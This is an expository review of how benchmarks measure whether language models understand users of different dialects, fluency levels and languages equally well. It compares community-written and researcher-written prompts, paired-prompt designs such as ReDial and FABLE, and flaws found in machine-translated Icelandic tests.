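# Community-written and researcher-written tests of whether AI systems understand different people equally well

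## What the two kinds of test are and what they try to measure

People use the same language in different ways, and chatbots built on large language models may understand some people's written requests more often than others'. Testing this requires a set of requests, a system to answer them, and a person or program to judge the answers. Some tests use requests that users or members of a particular community wrote in their own words. Others use requests that researchers wrote, selected or altered for the test.

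In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) present a question from a person whose doctor has told them to get more iron, and who asks, "How to do this without non-veg?" They composed it in Indian English after interviewing health organisations in India about what people ask. "Non-veg" means food with meat or fish in it, so the person wants vegetarian sources of iron. A system could misread the double negative and recommend liver, or take "veg" to mean vegetables and suggest ways of getting iron without eating greens.

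### Understanding, knowledge, correctness and preference

Suppose instead that the system replies with lentils, spinach and dried apricots. A test could record four things about that exchange: whether the system understood "without non-veg" as the writer intended, whether it had the facts about iron in plant foods, whether the reply it sent was correct, and whether the person liked it. One can be true without another. A system can understand the question but lack the facts, and a person can like a warm, confident reply that is wrong.

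Understanding and knowledge are the hardest to separate, because a failure of either one usually looks like a wrong answer. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to address this problem. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about national statistics, such as the total fertility rate, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The team asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. If a model gives the correct British figure in English but not in Yorùbá, it has learned the fact and the language caused the error. If it misses the Nigerian figure in all five languages, it probably never learned the fact, and this accounted for most of the failures on Nigerian statistics.

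The team also ran a version in which models read the question in a Nigerian language but answered in English. This hardly helped, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá lacks that fact. That seems right in most cases, since the same models did badly on the same questions in English. But models answering in English still had to read the Yorùbá question, so this version only removed the difficulty of writing Yorùbá. The British and American questions are better evidence on reading, because models often answered them correctly in English but incorrectly in Yorùbá.

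Correctness is easier to record, provided that the scorer accepts a right answer in any form. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took answers that the reading test DROP counts as correct and changed only the spelling, the date format or the way of writing the time. DROP's official exact-match scorer then accepted a third of the changed answers. The margin of error is wide, but the result is clear enough to show that a system can lose marks for a correct answer written in a user's own format, such as a date with the day before the month.

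The best-known record of preference is Chatbot Arena, a free public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe. A visitor types any prompt at all, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can carry on the conversation, then presses one of four buttons: the first answer is better, the second is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because it is difficult to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading scale. They turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system *m* a strength ξ_m and sets the probability that *m* beats a rival *m′* at

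1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)).

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a system one unit ahead wins about 73% of the time. By April 2025 the site had been renamed LMArena and had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between two models without giving a reason. A visitor whose request one model misread will probably vote for the other, so misunderstanding affects the ranking. Length, tone and plain error affect it too, and the votes alone can't separate these causes. If both models misread the request, the comparison between them shows nothing. Votes also depend on the visitor's own standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose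 by 1.71 percentage points a month, even though the models had not become worse at understanding anyone.

### Who writes the prompts, and who judges the answers

Most tests can be roughly classified by who writes the prompts and who judges the answers. A prompt is the text that a person or a test gives to the system. The person who writes a prompt is its author, and a person who judges the answers is a rater. On Chatbot Arena, the author and rater are the same person. A test set is community-authored when people recruited as users or as members of a group write its prompts in their own words. It is researcher-written when the people running the study write, select or systematically alter the prompts.

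Chiang and colleagues sort tests differently, by whether the questions are fixed or new and whether scores are based on known answers or on preference. This suits their concern that fixed questions may have appeared in models' training data. But it misses a distinction that matters for equal understanding, because it would group a fixed list of questions from farmers with a fixed list from software engineers.

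Knowing who wrote a test also doesn't establish whom its score applies to. Nayeem and Rafiei distinguish "source users", who supply a test's content and judgements, from "target users", the test's target population, whose needs the result should inform. All 16 well-known resources they audited documented something about their source users, but none clearly defined their target users. Readers therefore have to guess whether a score applies to everyone or only to the kind of people who write exam questions.

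Seven test sets show how the two questions work in practice. Two are Chatbot Arena and Samiksha, the Indian health test that Hamna and colleagues built. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 models. HUMAINE, from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), compares models using the judgements of 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. ReDial, from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), puts the same reasoning problems in standardised English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). FABLE, from *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), varies the fluency of the English in requests. SimpleQA measures whether models get single facts right. Three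 of these sets use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

| Test set | Who writes the prompts | Who judges the answers | What the score records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Any visitor to the site | The same visitor | Preference between two models |
| HUMAINE | Recruited participants, on any topic | The same participants | Preference on four qualities and overall |
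| PRISM | Recruited participants, within three types of conversation | The same participants, on a sliding scale | How good the author found each answer |
| Samiksha | Paid speakers of three Indian languages, on set health themes | Paid speakers, about half of them also authors, plus two LLM judges | Clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, completeness, and preference |
| ReDial | AAVE speakers, rewriting problems that researchers chose | Known answers and software tests | Correctness |
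| FABLE | Chinese-speaking users first, then a model that rewrites them in English | An LLM judge with a clean translation of the request | Quality and fluency of the answer |
| SimpleQA | The test's makers | An LLM judge that compares each answer with a known one | Correctness on single facts |

None of the seven sets above scores understanding separately, so it has to be inferred from correctness or preference. Samiksha comes closest, with a rating question on whether the answer directly addresses what the person asked, but the same question also covers whether the information is useful. Petrova and colleagues include understanding in an item called "Core Task Performance & Reasoning", where a model can score well by reasoning soundly about a slightly different question from the one asked. ReDial and SimpleQA count right answers, and the rest record some form of quality or liking. These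 seven sets don't cover the whole field, and other tests may come closer to measuring understanding. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) uses idioms, which is promising because taking an idiom literally is almost purely a failure of understanding.

The table also makes the split between community-written and researcher-written sets look cleaner than it is. PRISM's participants wrote whatever they liked, but they first had to choose between an open conversation, one about their values and one about something controversial. The researchers also instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so a request that needs a long answer would get a poor one however well the model understood it. In Samiksha, five civil-society organisations supplied the themes and the researchers wrote sample queries as examples. Fifteen data workers then each drafted about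 50 queries in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, and their employer, Karya, reviewed the drafts and sent some back for revision. The wording therefore came from the community, but the researchers helped shape the range of topics.

For ReDial, by contrast, the researchers chose the topics. Lin and colleagues picked 1,216 problems in arithmetic, logic, programming and planning from seven existing benchmarks. Thirteen AAVE speakers then reworded the problems and checked one another's versions for naturalness. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments in late 2024, and *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports new results on the same set. For FABLE, Zhou and colleagues started with requests that real users had typed in Chinese. They had a model turn each one into several English versions at set levels of skill in, for example, vocabulary and organisation.

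The difference between community-authored and researcher-written sets is a matter of degree. Chatbot Arena is close to the community-authored end. CAFFE, the framework in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), is close to the researcher-written end. In CAFFE, a model generates pairs of prompts from researchers' templates and a list of 1,508 combinations of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. For most sets in between, it is more useful to ask who controlled the topic, the wording and the judging than which kind of test it is.

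### From scores to an understanding gap

Some notation makes the target exact. Let *s*_g be the share of group *g*'s requests that a system understands. The understanding gap between groups A and B is then

*s*_A − *s*_B.

If a system understands 90 of every 100 requests from group A and 80 of every 100 from group B, the gap is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

Tests mostly record correctness or preference, so a gap in scores may not reflect a gap in understanding. In a hypothetical case, a system understands 90% of the requests from each of two groups, A and B. Of the requests it understands, it knows the answer to 80% of A's and 60% of B's, because B asks more about topics that its training data barely covers. If it never answers a misunderstood request correctly by luck, it gets 72% of A's requests right and 54% of B's, an 18-point gap even though it understands both groups equally well.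 Reading that gap as a difference in understanding would lead developers to work on dialects instead of the system's missing knowledge.

The problem in that example is that the two groups ask about different things. The part of a gap caused by this difference is the composition effect, and the part that remains when the groups ask about the same things is the within-topic effect. Researchers can remove the composition effect by using paired prompts, which have the same intended request but different wording. Both prompts in a pair require the same knowledge, so if the system succeeds far more often on one than on the other, the wording must be the cause.

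Even then, wording can affect answers in ways other than misreading. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to mirror the prompt's vocabulary and organisation in their answers. A person who writes a clumsy request for a formal letter may therefore get a clumsy letter back, even from a system that understood exactly what they wanted. This is arguably as serious a disadvantage as being misread, but it needs a different fix.

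Whatever a test records, its makers tend to summarize it in a headline score, a single average or rank for each system. This score combines the results of all groups, which hides any gap between them. Post-stratification makes the combined score fairer by weighting each group's results by its share of the target population, and Petrova and colleagues do this with census figures. But readers still need disaggregated results, meaning a separate result for each group, to measure the gap between groups.

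The best argument for letting participants write the prompts is that they bring requests researchers would not think of. One of Samiksha's Malayalam speakers asked whether it was true, as a friend had said, that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. A Hindi speaker asked what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed a baby straight after birth but the hospital doctors prevent it. Researchers working from a template seem unlikely to write either question, and a system that answers such questions badly fails people who might really ask them.

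Researchers can change one thing in a request and hold the rest fixed, which lets them identify what caused a difference in the responses. In the authoring checklist of *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, the first rule for paired prompts is "Only one variable changes; everything else is byte-identical." A change of dialect alters many words at once, so the checklist instead asks that the dialect version be identical in meaning, which someone has to judge. For *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study that rewrote real users' prompts in two gender-associated styles, annotators compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and judged the task identical in 98 of their 180 ratings.

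## Tests that keep the request fixed and change the wording

In a paired-prompt test, the same system answers two versions of each request, for example one in standardised English and one in a dialect. Researchers score both answers, subtract one score from the other, and average the differences over all pairs.

### What pairing removes

The score on any single request depends partly on its topic and difficulty and partly on its wording. For request *i*, call the first part *q*_i and the second part *w*_i, with A and B marking the two forms. The two scores are then

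*q*_i + *w*_iA and *q*_i + *w*_iB,

and the difference between them is

*w*_iA − *w*_iB.

Topic and difficulty drop out because they are the same on both sides.

Suppose a system answers 100 pairs. It gets both versions right in 70 pairs, both wrong in 12, only the standard version right in 14, and only the dialect version right in 4. It scores 84% on the standard versions and 74% on the dialect versions. The difference of 10 percentage points, (14 − 4) / 100, comes entirely from the 18 pairs where the results differ. McNemar's test, a common check for paired results, therefore uses only those 18. If wording made no difference, they should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

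The choice of requests still matters, though, because a paired gap is an average over them. If researchers add 100 easy requests that the system gets right in either form, the gap halves to 5 points, even though the system handles the dialect exactly as before.

The subtraction also assumes that the two forms mean the same thing. If the dialect version leaves out a number, the system loses marks for the missing information, and the lower score looks like an effect of dialect. How much to trust a paired test therefore depends largely on who wrote the second form and how carefully anyone compared it with the first.

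### Speakers who rewrite the problems

Lin and colleagues found thirteen writers through a data vendor for ReDial, a set of reasoning problems in standardised English and AAVE. The writers described themselves as proficient AAVE speakers. The team did not test this, because dialects have no definite boundaries and speakers of the same dialect differ. They gave the programming problems to writers with a background in computer science. Eleven writers gave details about themselves. All eleven were between 23 and 35 and had degrees, and nine were men.

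Writers were told to write whatever would sound natural in the dialect. They could add fillers but had to leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged. For example, "John is raising money for a school trip" became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip." The annotation page blocked copying and pasting to discourage writers from using an AI assistant.

After the speakers' own check for naturalness, people who did not speak AAVE checked that the essential information was still there. GPT-4o then judged three times whether the new version was a valid paraphrase. The team reviewed any pair it rejected all three times and sent faulty versions back to the writers. This procedure should catch a missing number, but it is less likely to catch a phrase that means something slightly different in AAVE, because the people checking the meaning didn't speak it.

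Lin and colleagues then ran 13 models from five families between September and December 2024. The figures below are the percentages of problems each model solved.

| Model | Standardised English | AAVE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
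| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 |
| Average of all 13 models | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

Every model did worse in AAVE, and only Llama 3 8B's drop could plausibly be due to chance. All of these models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a single average can hide.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap came from planning problems, which make up a fifth of the set. These problems ask how quickly someone could finish a list of steps when some steps have to wait for others. GPT-4o solved 78% of them in standardised English and 31% in AAVE. When the team told it to think step by step, it solved 76% and 66%. A model that couldn't understand the AAVE versions would probably not gain 35 points from being told to reason at greater length. So most of the loss on planning problems seems to come from how GPT-4o worked out its answers, and a smaller part from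 misunderstanding the questions.

Other errors look more like misreading. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark rather than an instruction about what to name the function. Code with the wrong function name fails the automatic tests, even if the rest is correct.

In at least one case, the rewrite may be at fault. In the problem, a man sells boxes of gingerbread and apple pie, with four fewer boxes of apple pie sold on Saturday than on Sunday. The AAVE version then says that on Sunday he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie." GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, identified the contradiction with the difference of four, and got stuck. That reading is the natural one, and many people would get stuck in the same place, but Lin and colleagues treat the result as a failure of reasoning. A few pairs like this would barely change an average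 over 1,216 pairs, but a few dozen could account for a noticeable share of a small gap such as GPT-o1's.

The standard versions also come from published benchmarks, some of them years old, so a model may have been trained on the original text. It would then do better on that text for reasons unrelated to dialect, and any rewrite, even one in standardised English, would remove the advantage. Lin and colleagues replaced the function names in the programming problems to make memorisation less useful, but their main comparison doesn't include a new paraphrase in standardised English. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's score fell most on the planning problems, which came out only in early 2024, a few months before the version of GPT-4o they tested.

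A newer study, *The Dialect Tax*, found the same kind of accuracy gap in every model family and at every size. It reworded ReDial's instructions, added a correctness check and ran about 300 problems per condition on eight models, including GPT-5.5. Models normally read text in chunks learned from training data, and AAVE spellings break into more chunks than standard ones, which might put the dialect at a disadvantage from the start. To remove that difference, the study also ran nine smaller models on text split into single characters. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the disadvantage seems to come mostly from what the models learned.

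### People who write their own version

Lin and colleagues' writers had the standard text in front of them, but Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, gave people more freedom. They took 100 examples from each of ten datasets, showed participants the task and the answer the model should reach, and had them write the missing part of the prompt. They collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers, or about a dozen versions of each example.

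On tasks with an objectively right answer, the advantage for native speakers was small. GPT-4o was correct on 94% of native speakers' prompts and 93% of non-native speakers' prompts, and GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku showed no significant difference. GPT-4o did better for non-native speakers on one task, in which participants wrote food reviews and the model had to predict the rating each writer intended. It was correct for 84% of non-native speakers' reviews and 77% of native speakers' reviews. When it was wrong about native speakers' reviews, its predictions were more often too high.

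That reversal is hard to explain by how good anyone's English is. People from different places probably praise a mediocre product differently, so a model that takes "pretty good" literally will overestimate how much some reviewers liked the product. Because participants chose what to say as well as how to say it, their versions match each other less closely than ReDial's do. They are probably closer to what people type, but a difference between groups could come from the content or the wording.

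Reusens and colleagues required participants to have English at a high-school or university level, and they discarded prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task. These are reasonable ways to keep the data clean, but they probably kept the gap small by excluding some of the people whom a chatbot is most likely to misread. The team also told the models whether the writer was a native speaker. When this information was correct, all five models did significantly better for native speakers on the objective tasks, including the models that had previously treated the groups alike. At least some of the disadvantage in that experiment came from the label, since the prompts were unchanged.

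### FABLE and graded fluency

Zhou and colleagues built FABLE to find out which features of someone's English cause trouble, something a comparison of native with non-native speakers can't show. They started with two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and ShareLM, and kept the opening message of each conversation that involved writing, such as drafting an email, editing a text or composing a story.

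A model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, translated the Chinese requests into clean English, which served as a record of what each user meant. Another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote versions at different levels of skill. The levels come from a 1981 marking scheme for essays by learners of English, which grades content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout), each from 1 to 4. Each request could get ten versions with random combinations of levels and four with the same level in all five categories. After removing faulty output, the team had 190,911 versions. In one of the least fluent, a request for help with an email begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate."

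The test ran a random sample of 5,000 variants on 34 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the answers from 1 to 5.

This judge receives the answer and the clean translation, not the clumsy request, so it grades the answer against what the user meant. A judge shown only the clumsy version could misread it in the same way as the model and reward an answer to the wrong question. Grading against the intended request brings FABLE closer to measuring understanding than a test that checks whether an answer fits the request's wording.

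Each extra point on a fluency scale went with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, depending on the scale. Moving from the bottom of a scale to the top, a difference of three points, went with an increase of 0.12 to 0.42. A tenfold increase in model size went with an increase of about 0.21. On the scales most strongly associated with quality, a two-point increase in fluency therefore went with at least as large an improvement as switching to a model ten times larger.

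Zhou and colleagues got that result by fitting a regression across all the sampled variants, controlling for the length of the prompt and answer and for the size and family of the model. Although the data contains variants of the same request, the result isn't an average of the differences between them. Each request has at most 14 variants, and only 5,000 of the 190,911 variants were sampled, so most are the only variant of their request in the sample. Differences in topic could therefore affect the result. If people with vague requests also tend to want things that models do badly, some of that could show up as an effect of fluency.

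A second analysis used three models and pairs of Chinese requests with similar meanings, each translated at a different level of English. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse answers. This supports the general finding but not a simple rule that more fluent English gets a better answer.

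The content scale is the hardest to interpret. The translating model was instructed to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate" at level 1 and to supply specific, relevant details at level 4. Someone who leaves out what the email is for has made a different request, and no system could be expected to guess the rest. Content and mechanics were the two scales with the largest effects, but mechanics is much better evidence about wording, because misspelling a word usually doesn't change the request.

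To check whether translation preserved the meaning, people rated 100 of the variants. The average was 4.13 out of 5, where 5 meant that nothing was lost. That is respectable for deliberately bad English, but some requests lost meaning. This can distort the scores because the judge sees the original request. If the original asks for 120 words and the clumsy version drops the limit, the judge can mark the answer down for being too long. The problem would be serious if the least fluent versions lost the most meaning. The ratings show no sign of that, since the correlations between fluency level and preserved meaning lie between −0.11 and 0.07, but with only 100 ratings, a modest relationship could easily go unnoticed.

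The judge's scores on 100 answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two people's scores. That is high enough to detect a broad tendency across thousands of answers, but too low to trust the grade on any one of them. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 34 models, so it graded its own answers. This is probably a minor problem here, because favouring its own answers at every level of fluency would raise its average without creating a link between fluency and quality.

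FABLE also scores only the first answer, although many real users write back when it isn't what they wanted. Zhou and colleagues argue that the first answer matters anyway, because having to explain again takes time that a fluent writer saves. That is fair, but the test doesn't measure how much time. A system that sensibly asks what the user meant would also probably get a low mark for helpfulness, even if its next reply would have been a good answer.

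### Models that imitate a person

Another approach is to describe somebody and have a model write as that person would. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) created 1,200 personas by combining 100 short character descriptions with 12 attributes, such as being a teenager, having Spanish as a native language or not having finished high school. A model then rewrote the prompts of three benchmarks in each persona's style. The benchmarks cover reading comprehension, commonsense questions and programming for data analysis.

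The researchers controlled their test more carefully than most. They used a model to check whether the correct answer still followed from each rewritten passage, and discarded the passages where it didn't. They also had the same model rewrite everything in standard American English. If scores fall for the personas but not for the standard rewrite, the cause must be the style, because both versions went through the same process.

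Style affected the models' scores. Qwen-3 32B, one of the ten models tested, answered 78% of the commonsense questions correctly in the versions by the best-scoring quarter of personas and 73% in those by the worst-scoring quarter. On the programming problems, the figures were 18% and 12%. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks, and nine of them had "less than high school-educated" in their description.

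This experiment can't show that models serve people with little schooling badly, though they may well do so. Truong and colleagues say that their personas do not represent how real groups write. They measured how well models handle another model's imitation of how such a person writes, and that imitation could be a caricature. The results also vary by task. If a style is hard to follow, different models should do worse with the same personas. They did so on reading comprehension, where the correlation between models was 0.84, and to some extent on programming, where it was 0.44. On the commonsense questions it was 0.07, so the five-point spread there doesn't identify any style that is difficult for models in general.

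Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, began by surveying 51 people, nearly all of them technical, about how they try out new models. Of these, 82% said they test models informally on their own prompts. The most common method was to try a task from their own work. 86% had come across a model that felt quite different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

The team then automated the habit by having a model take a description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python, and rewrite a standard programming problem as that user might put it. Other models then compare two answers from the user's point of view, with a correct answer always beating an incorrect one. For the beginner, these judges chose GPT-5.1 over the older GPT-4o on only 9% of problems in their original wording, but on 94% in the personalised wording. With neutral paraphrases, which changed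 the words but added nothing about the user, the figure was 8%.

Those neutral paraphrases are the most useful part of the design for studying wording, because they show that rewriting alone did not cause the change. But the personalised prompts also differ in length, background, constraints and the style of answer they call for. A beginner who wants each line explained is asking for more than working code. The result is therefore better evidence that people want different things than that models misunderstand some people. Even the finding about preference is provisional, because the check of these judgements against human ones was inconclusive for the personalised prompts. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that people found the longer answers harder to compare.

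### Can a model stand in for a speaker?

Rewriting by machine is so much cheaper than hiring speakers that most large tests will probably rely on it. Researchers could measure what is lost by having speakers rewrite one copy of a set of problems and a program rewrite another, then comparing how far the scores fall on each.

Lin and colleagues used published rules to insert features of AAVE grammar into ReDial's standard problems, at increasing density, and tested five models on the results. Scores generally fell as the density rose. But for every model except Phi-3 Mini, a small model, even the densest version lowered scores less than the speakers' rewrites did. In a separate comparison, they added spelling mistakes to the standard problems until the text was as unpredictable to a model as the AAVE versions, and the larger models still did worse on AAVE.

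Their explanation is that rules cover grammar but miss the way people talk. The word "up" is among those that best separate the speakers' versions from the originals, though it is not a well-known feature of AAVE. Speakers use it in phrases such as "wrap it up", where the standard text has "encode the answer", and no list of grammatical features would produce that substitution.

This is plausible, but free rewriting could produce the same result. A rule alters a verb and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, while a person who rewrites a whole paragraph can change its meaning by accident, as seems to have happened with the apple pies. The speakers' versions are also further from any text that the models may have memorised. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore come from the rewriting rather than from dialect. A free paraphrase in standardised English, written by people under the same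 instructions, would help to separate the two effects.

Machine-made dialect can also err in the opposite direction. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) showed earlier synthetic text to native speakers of several kinds of English, who found much of it exaggerated or old-fashioned. One system had an Irish user begin a question with "Thou have any tips". The paper also found that models learned to delete expressions of time, which would spoil a paired test by making some answerable questions unanswerable. The models were following an example in a model-written guideline, which illustrated a rule about tenses by changing "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum."

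Oh and colleagues had native linguists approve each feature and rate how common it is. Annotators who compared the resulting dialogues with those from earlier methods found the new ones more natural 98.8% of the time. The earlier dialogues were also synthetic, however, and the comparison doesn't show whether a speaker would mistake the new ones for real dialogues, or whether they are as difficult for a model as a message the speaker wrote.

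These results make it hard to correct for the use of synthetic text, because rules that leave out conversational habits probably make a gap look too small, while exaggerated dialect and deleted details make it look too large. The size of some newer datasets also makes them harder to check. *PersonaFactory* (2026) contains rewrites conditioned on 13,714 language varieties and leaves the question of how faithful they are to future work, since answering it would take native speakers of each variety. Until someone does that work, such a collection is useful for finding prompts that a model handles badly, but it is poor evidence of how well the model serves any actual community.

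### Requests that never become pairs

Someone has to choose the requests that these tests reword. ReDial's writers decided how to word a problem about ducks' eggs or a school trip, but they had no say in whether it was worth asking. Every problem has an answer that a program can check. A system could do equally well on both versions in all 1,216 pairs and still fail AAVE speakers on the things they most often need help with, if those are medical letters or disputes with a landlord.

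FABLE avoids part of this difficulty because its requests come from people who wanted help. But Zhou and colleagues kept only five kinds of writing task and removed the shortest and longest prompts and those that mix languages. The test therefore leaves out bilingual users who switch to Chinese halfway through an English sentence, who are surely among the people a system might misunderstand. FABLE's Chinese-speaking users may also want help with different things when they write in English, perhaps because they use English at work and Chinese at home.

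The need for equal meaning also excludes differences in how much people spell out. ReDial's writers had to keep all the vital information, so each AAVE problem is as complete as the original. Outside a test, a question like "How to do this without non-veg?" makes sense only to a reader who knows what "this" refers to and what kind of diet the writer has in mind. A researcher who turns that question into a pair has to fill in the missing parts in both versions, and that may remove what would have caused a misunderstanding.

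## What changes when speakers of a language write the questions themselves

The best-known multilingual tests also use the same questions in every language, because their makers translated them from English. This makes scores in Spanish and Swahili easy to compare, but speakers of those languages had no say in choosing the questions. Test makers can instead have a model generate questions from local texts, or have speakers write new ones. Each method produces different questions, with different faults.

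### One question by each route

Icelandic has clear examples of the two cheaper methods. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines the tests behind two public rankings of models in Icelandic. One test is a machine translation of ARC, a set of science questions for American schoolchildren. One of the original questions is about how people benefit from Louis Pasteur's process for reducing the bacteria in milk. In the Icelandic version, Pasteur becomes "Louis Guðmundsson", apparently because the translating model replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones.

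The damage there is small, because the question still describes the process. A mistake in one question from the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, is worse. The answer options are all places, and the correct one is Turkey, but the Icelandic text has *kalkúnn*, which means the bird. A system that understood the passage perfectly could reasonably reject that option and be marked wrong. Even a flawless translation keeps the original topics. For example, another ARC question is about why Nevada gets so little rain, which Icelandic pupils have no particular reason to know.

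For MultiWikiQA, a model generated questions from Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. One question, based on an article about the Icelandic philosopher Salvör Nordal, asks which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The article mentions no Sigurjón, and the only Icelander ever to have that name has no connection to it, but the answer key gives Salvör's parents. The question has a local subject, but a system that reads carefully and replies that the article doesn't say will be marked wrong, while one that looks for any couple connected with the name Nordal will be marked right.

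For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write questions from popular Wikipedia pages in their own language, on topics that other annotators had rated as locally relevant. The instructions required questions whose answers would never change. For example, a question about how many medals the Dutch runner Sifan Hassan has won had to specify a period, such as 2018 to 2022. This makes the question easy to score, but someone chatting about athletics would probably leave out the dates, so the question doesn't test whether a system can work out what they had in mind.

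### How many questions are faulty

Ingimundarson and colleagues randomly sampled a tenth of the questions in each of 12 Icelandic tests, up to 250 per test. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each sampled question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Severely flawed" covered wrong answers and very poor machine translation.

| Icelandic test | How its makers produced it | Result for the sample |
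|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | None valid |
| MMLU | Machine translation | Fewer than 10% valid |
| ARC, version used by the EuroEval ranking | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, version used by the company Miðeind | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | Generated by a model, with no corrections | Fewer than half valid |
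| WinoGrande | Translated by people and adapted to Iceland | None severely flawed |

This is strong evidence against unchecked machine output in Icelandic, but weaker evidence that speakers must write the questions themselves. WinoGrande did well even though it is a translation. GPT-4o generated the original questions for IcelandicQA, but people checked and corrected them, and the test did much better than MultiWikiQA. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced both versions of ARC, so the difference between them must come from how the makers used it.

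Text from native speakers can also make a bad test. ScaLA tests whether AI systems can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and its Icelandic sentences come mostly from transcripts of parliamentary speeches. One supposedly correct sentence has the note "Speaker rings" in the middle, which marks when an MP ran out of time. For other items, a program deleted a word to make the sentence ungrammatical, but some sentences were still grammatical without it. Nobody who knew Icelandic seems to have checked the program's changes.

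The annotators knew which tests were machine-made, which may have made them stricter. They agreed poorly on HellaSwag, but they disagreed only about whether each item was flawed or severely flawed. The labels also don't distinguish clumsy Icelandic, which a model may handle well, from a wrong answer key. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether the faults change how models rank.

Machine translation does much better in some languages than in Icelandic. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate popular English tests into 60 other languages for *MUBENCH*. They had people rate 100 of the translated questions in each of nine languages, alongside human translations of the same questions. The machine translations averaged 4.71 out of 5 for preserving meaning, and the human ones averaged 4.74. The machine translations were clearly worse only in Chinese, at 3.85 against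 4.31. All nine languages, which include Spanish, German and Japanese, have far more text online than Icelandic, so these ratings don't contradict the Icelandic error rates.

Even good translation doesn't add local content, and keeping the languages parallel can remove some. Each language added to a parallel set can only narrow its range of topics. Han and colleagues dropped a question from all 61 languages when their checks flagged it as culturally unsuitable in one. Together with the checks on translation quality, this removed about 9% of the items.

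### Separating the language from the content

A translated question and a local one differ in content as well as wording, so comparing their scores doesn't show which of the two matters. Hupkes and Bogoychev deal with this by translating in both directions. They collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including English. Translators put the 30 non-English sets into English and the English set into the other 30 languages. For Bengali, this gives four sets:

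| | Asked in Bengali | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bengali speakers | A | B |
| Questions written by English speakers | C | D |

Sets A and B contain the same questions in different languages, so subtracting the score on B from the score on A shows the effect of the language. Subtracting the score on C from the score on A shows the effect of the content, because both sets are in Bengali.

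The content of the questions had a large effect on scores in some languages. Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored between 22 points lower and 14 points higher on local questions than on questions translated from English. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference ranged from 21 points lower to 15 points higher. The published results use 250 questions per set, so chance could easily produce a difference of eight points but is very unlikely to produce one of 22.

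These differences mostly cancelled out when averaged over the 30 languages. The average effect of content was less than one point for each of the three best models, and the 11 models ranked in the same order on either kind of question. Someone choosing between models could therefore use the translated questions, but they could badly mislead someone who wants to know which speakers a model serves worst, because the order of the languages changed a good deal between the two kinds.

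The three best models scored three to six points higher when a local question was asked in the local language rather than in English, even though models usually work best in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that models often can't use in English what they learned in another language. Of the questions that the best models got right in either language, they got fewer than half right in both.

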